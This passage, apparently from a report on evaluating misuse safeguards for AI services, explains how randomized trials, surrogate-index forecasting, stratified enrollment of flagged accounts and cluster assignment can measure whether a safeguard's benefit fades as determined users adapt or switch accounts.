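where the numbers in brackets show whether the change is on in each period up to T. The ordinary surrogate index instead suits a treatment that stops when the trial ends, such as a job training course, so its sequence is 1, …, 1, 0, …, 0. The two effects differ if the safeguard keeps changing behavior after the trial would have ended.

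Huang and colleagues propose to predict the later effect in three steps:

1. Use the trial to learn how behavior in one period predicts behavior in the next, separately for people with and without the treatment.
2. Apply that relationship repeatedly, using each period's prediction as the starting point for the next, until the date of interest.
3. Predict the outcome on that date in each arm and subtract.

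The method assumes that behavior measured at the end of each period captures everything about past treatment that matters later. It also assumes that the relationship between one period and the next stays the same.

They tested it on two experiments with the search function of the Chinese app WeChat, where the outcome was how many days a week people searched. In the first, with 1.3 million users, two weeks of data predicted the effect in week seven to within about 5%. The second followed 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. The effect showed no clear downward trend for the first seven weeks but then declined steadily, and WeChat decided not to launch the feature. With eight to ten weeks of data, the method's average bias was 0.05 to 0.16, compared with about 0.27 for assuming that the early effect would last. But the method's predictions varied more, so its mean squared error was higher.

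Adaptation to a safeguard would be harder to forecast. Search habits change gradually, but if one attacker publishes a workaround, many others can use it the same day, and a relationship learned from earlier weeks would not predict this. Huang and colleagues also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's behavior, which is reasonable for people using search but not for attackers who share methods. More people will look for a workaround once everyone has the safeguard, so even a long trial on a small share of accounts may understate how quickly the benefit fades.

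### Trials designed for the few

To learn how determined users respond, a company can deliberately enroll more of them. A trial of 100,000 randomly chosen accounts would include only about 200. If earlier severe flags reliably identified determined users, the company could enroll all of the roughly 19,600 such accounts in the example, along with a random sample of the others. It would then randomly assign the change within each group. This satisfies the random-assignment condition that Athey and colleagues set for the surrogate index. The analyst estimates the effect τₖ in each group k and weights it by the group's share pₖ of all accounts:

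τ = Σₖ pₖ τₖ

Within the severe group, the company could also count the harm itself. If these accounts continued to do harm at a rate of 1,410 per 100,000, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 3,500 accounts per arm, instead of 1.2 million from the general population. Detecting a 22.5% fall would take all 19,600 accounts and about two periods. The earlier trial of all previously flagged accounts would take just as long, but investigators would have ten times as many accounts to examine. The result would not apply to determined users without a record, and half of the riskiest accounts would have to go without the change during the trial.

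The company can limit displacement between the arms by assigning the change to whole groups of linked accounts, as suggested earlier for holdback groups. Accounts that share a payment card, device or organization would form a group, and any new account linked to a group would get the same assignment. Users who hide the link between their accounts could still switch accounts to escape the change, and determined users have the most reason to do so.

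Assigning accounts by group also makes the data less informative, because one group may be responsible for several cases. If each harmful group produced three cases, the trial would need three times as many cases for the same precision, about 830 instead of 277 in the arm without the change. The analyst should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the number of harmful groups, not the number of accounts.

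A company can measure displacement within its own service by varying the share of accounts that get the change. It might give the change to 10% of the groups of linked accounts in some randomly chosen regions and 90% in others. If accounts without the change get severe flags more often in the 90% regions, users are probably moving between accounts. Detecting a 10% increase in severe flags would take at least 825,000 accounts without the change in each kind of region. Detecting the same increase in serious misuse would take more than 40 million, so the company would have to rely on severe flags.

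The company can also use the staggered rollout described earlier to measure adaptation, by comparing waves that have had the change for different lengths of time. In the third period, users in the first wave have had two more periods to find workarounds than those in the third. If severe flags are more common in the first wave, the benefit is probably fading. This comparison works only while people don't share their workarounds, because a published one would reach every wave at once.

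A trial on one company's accounts cannot follow users to other services. Companies could look for the same people by comparing identifiers from banned accounts, where privacy law allows. Downloaded models leave no record with any company, so the evidence would have to come from police investigations that establish which model an offender used.
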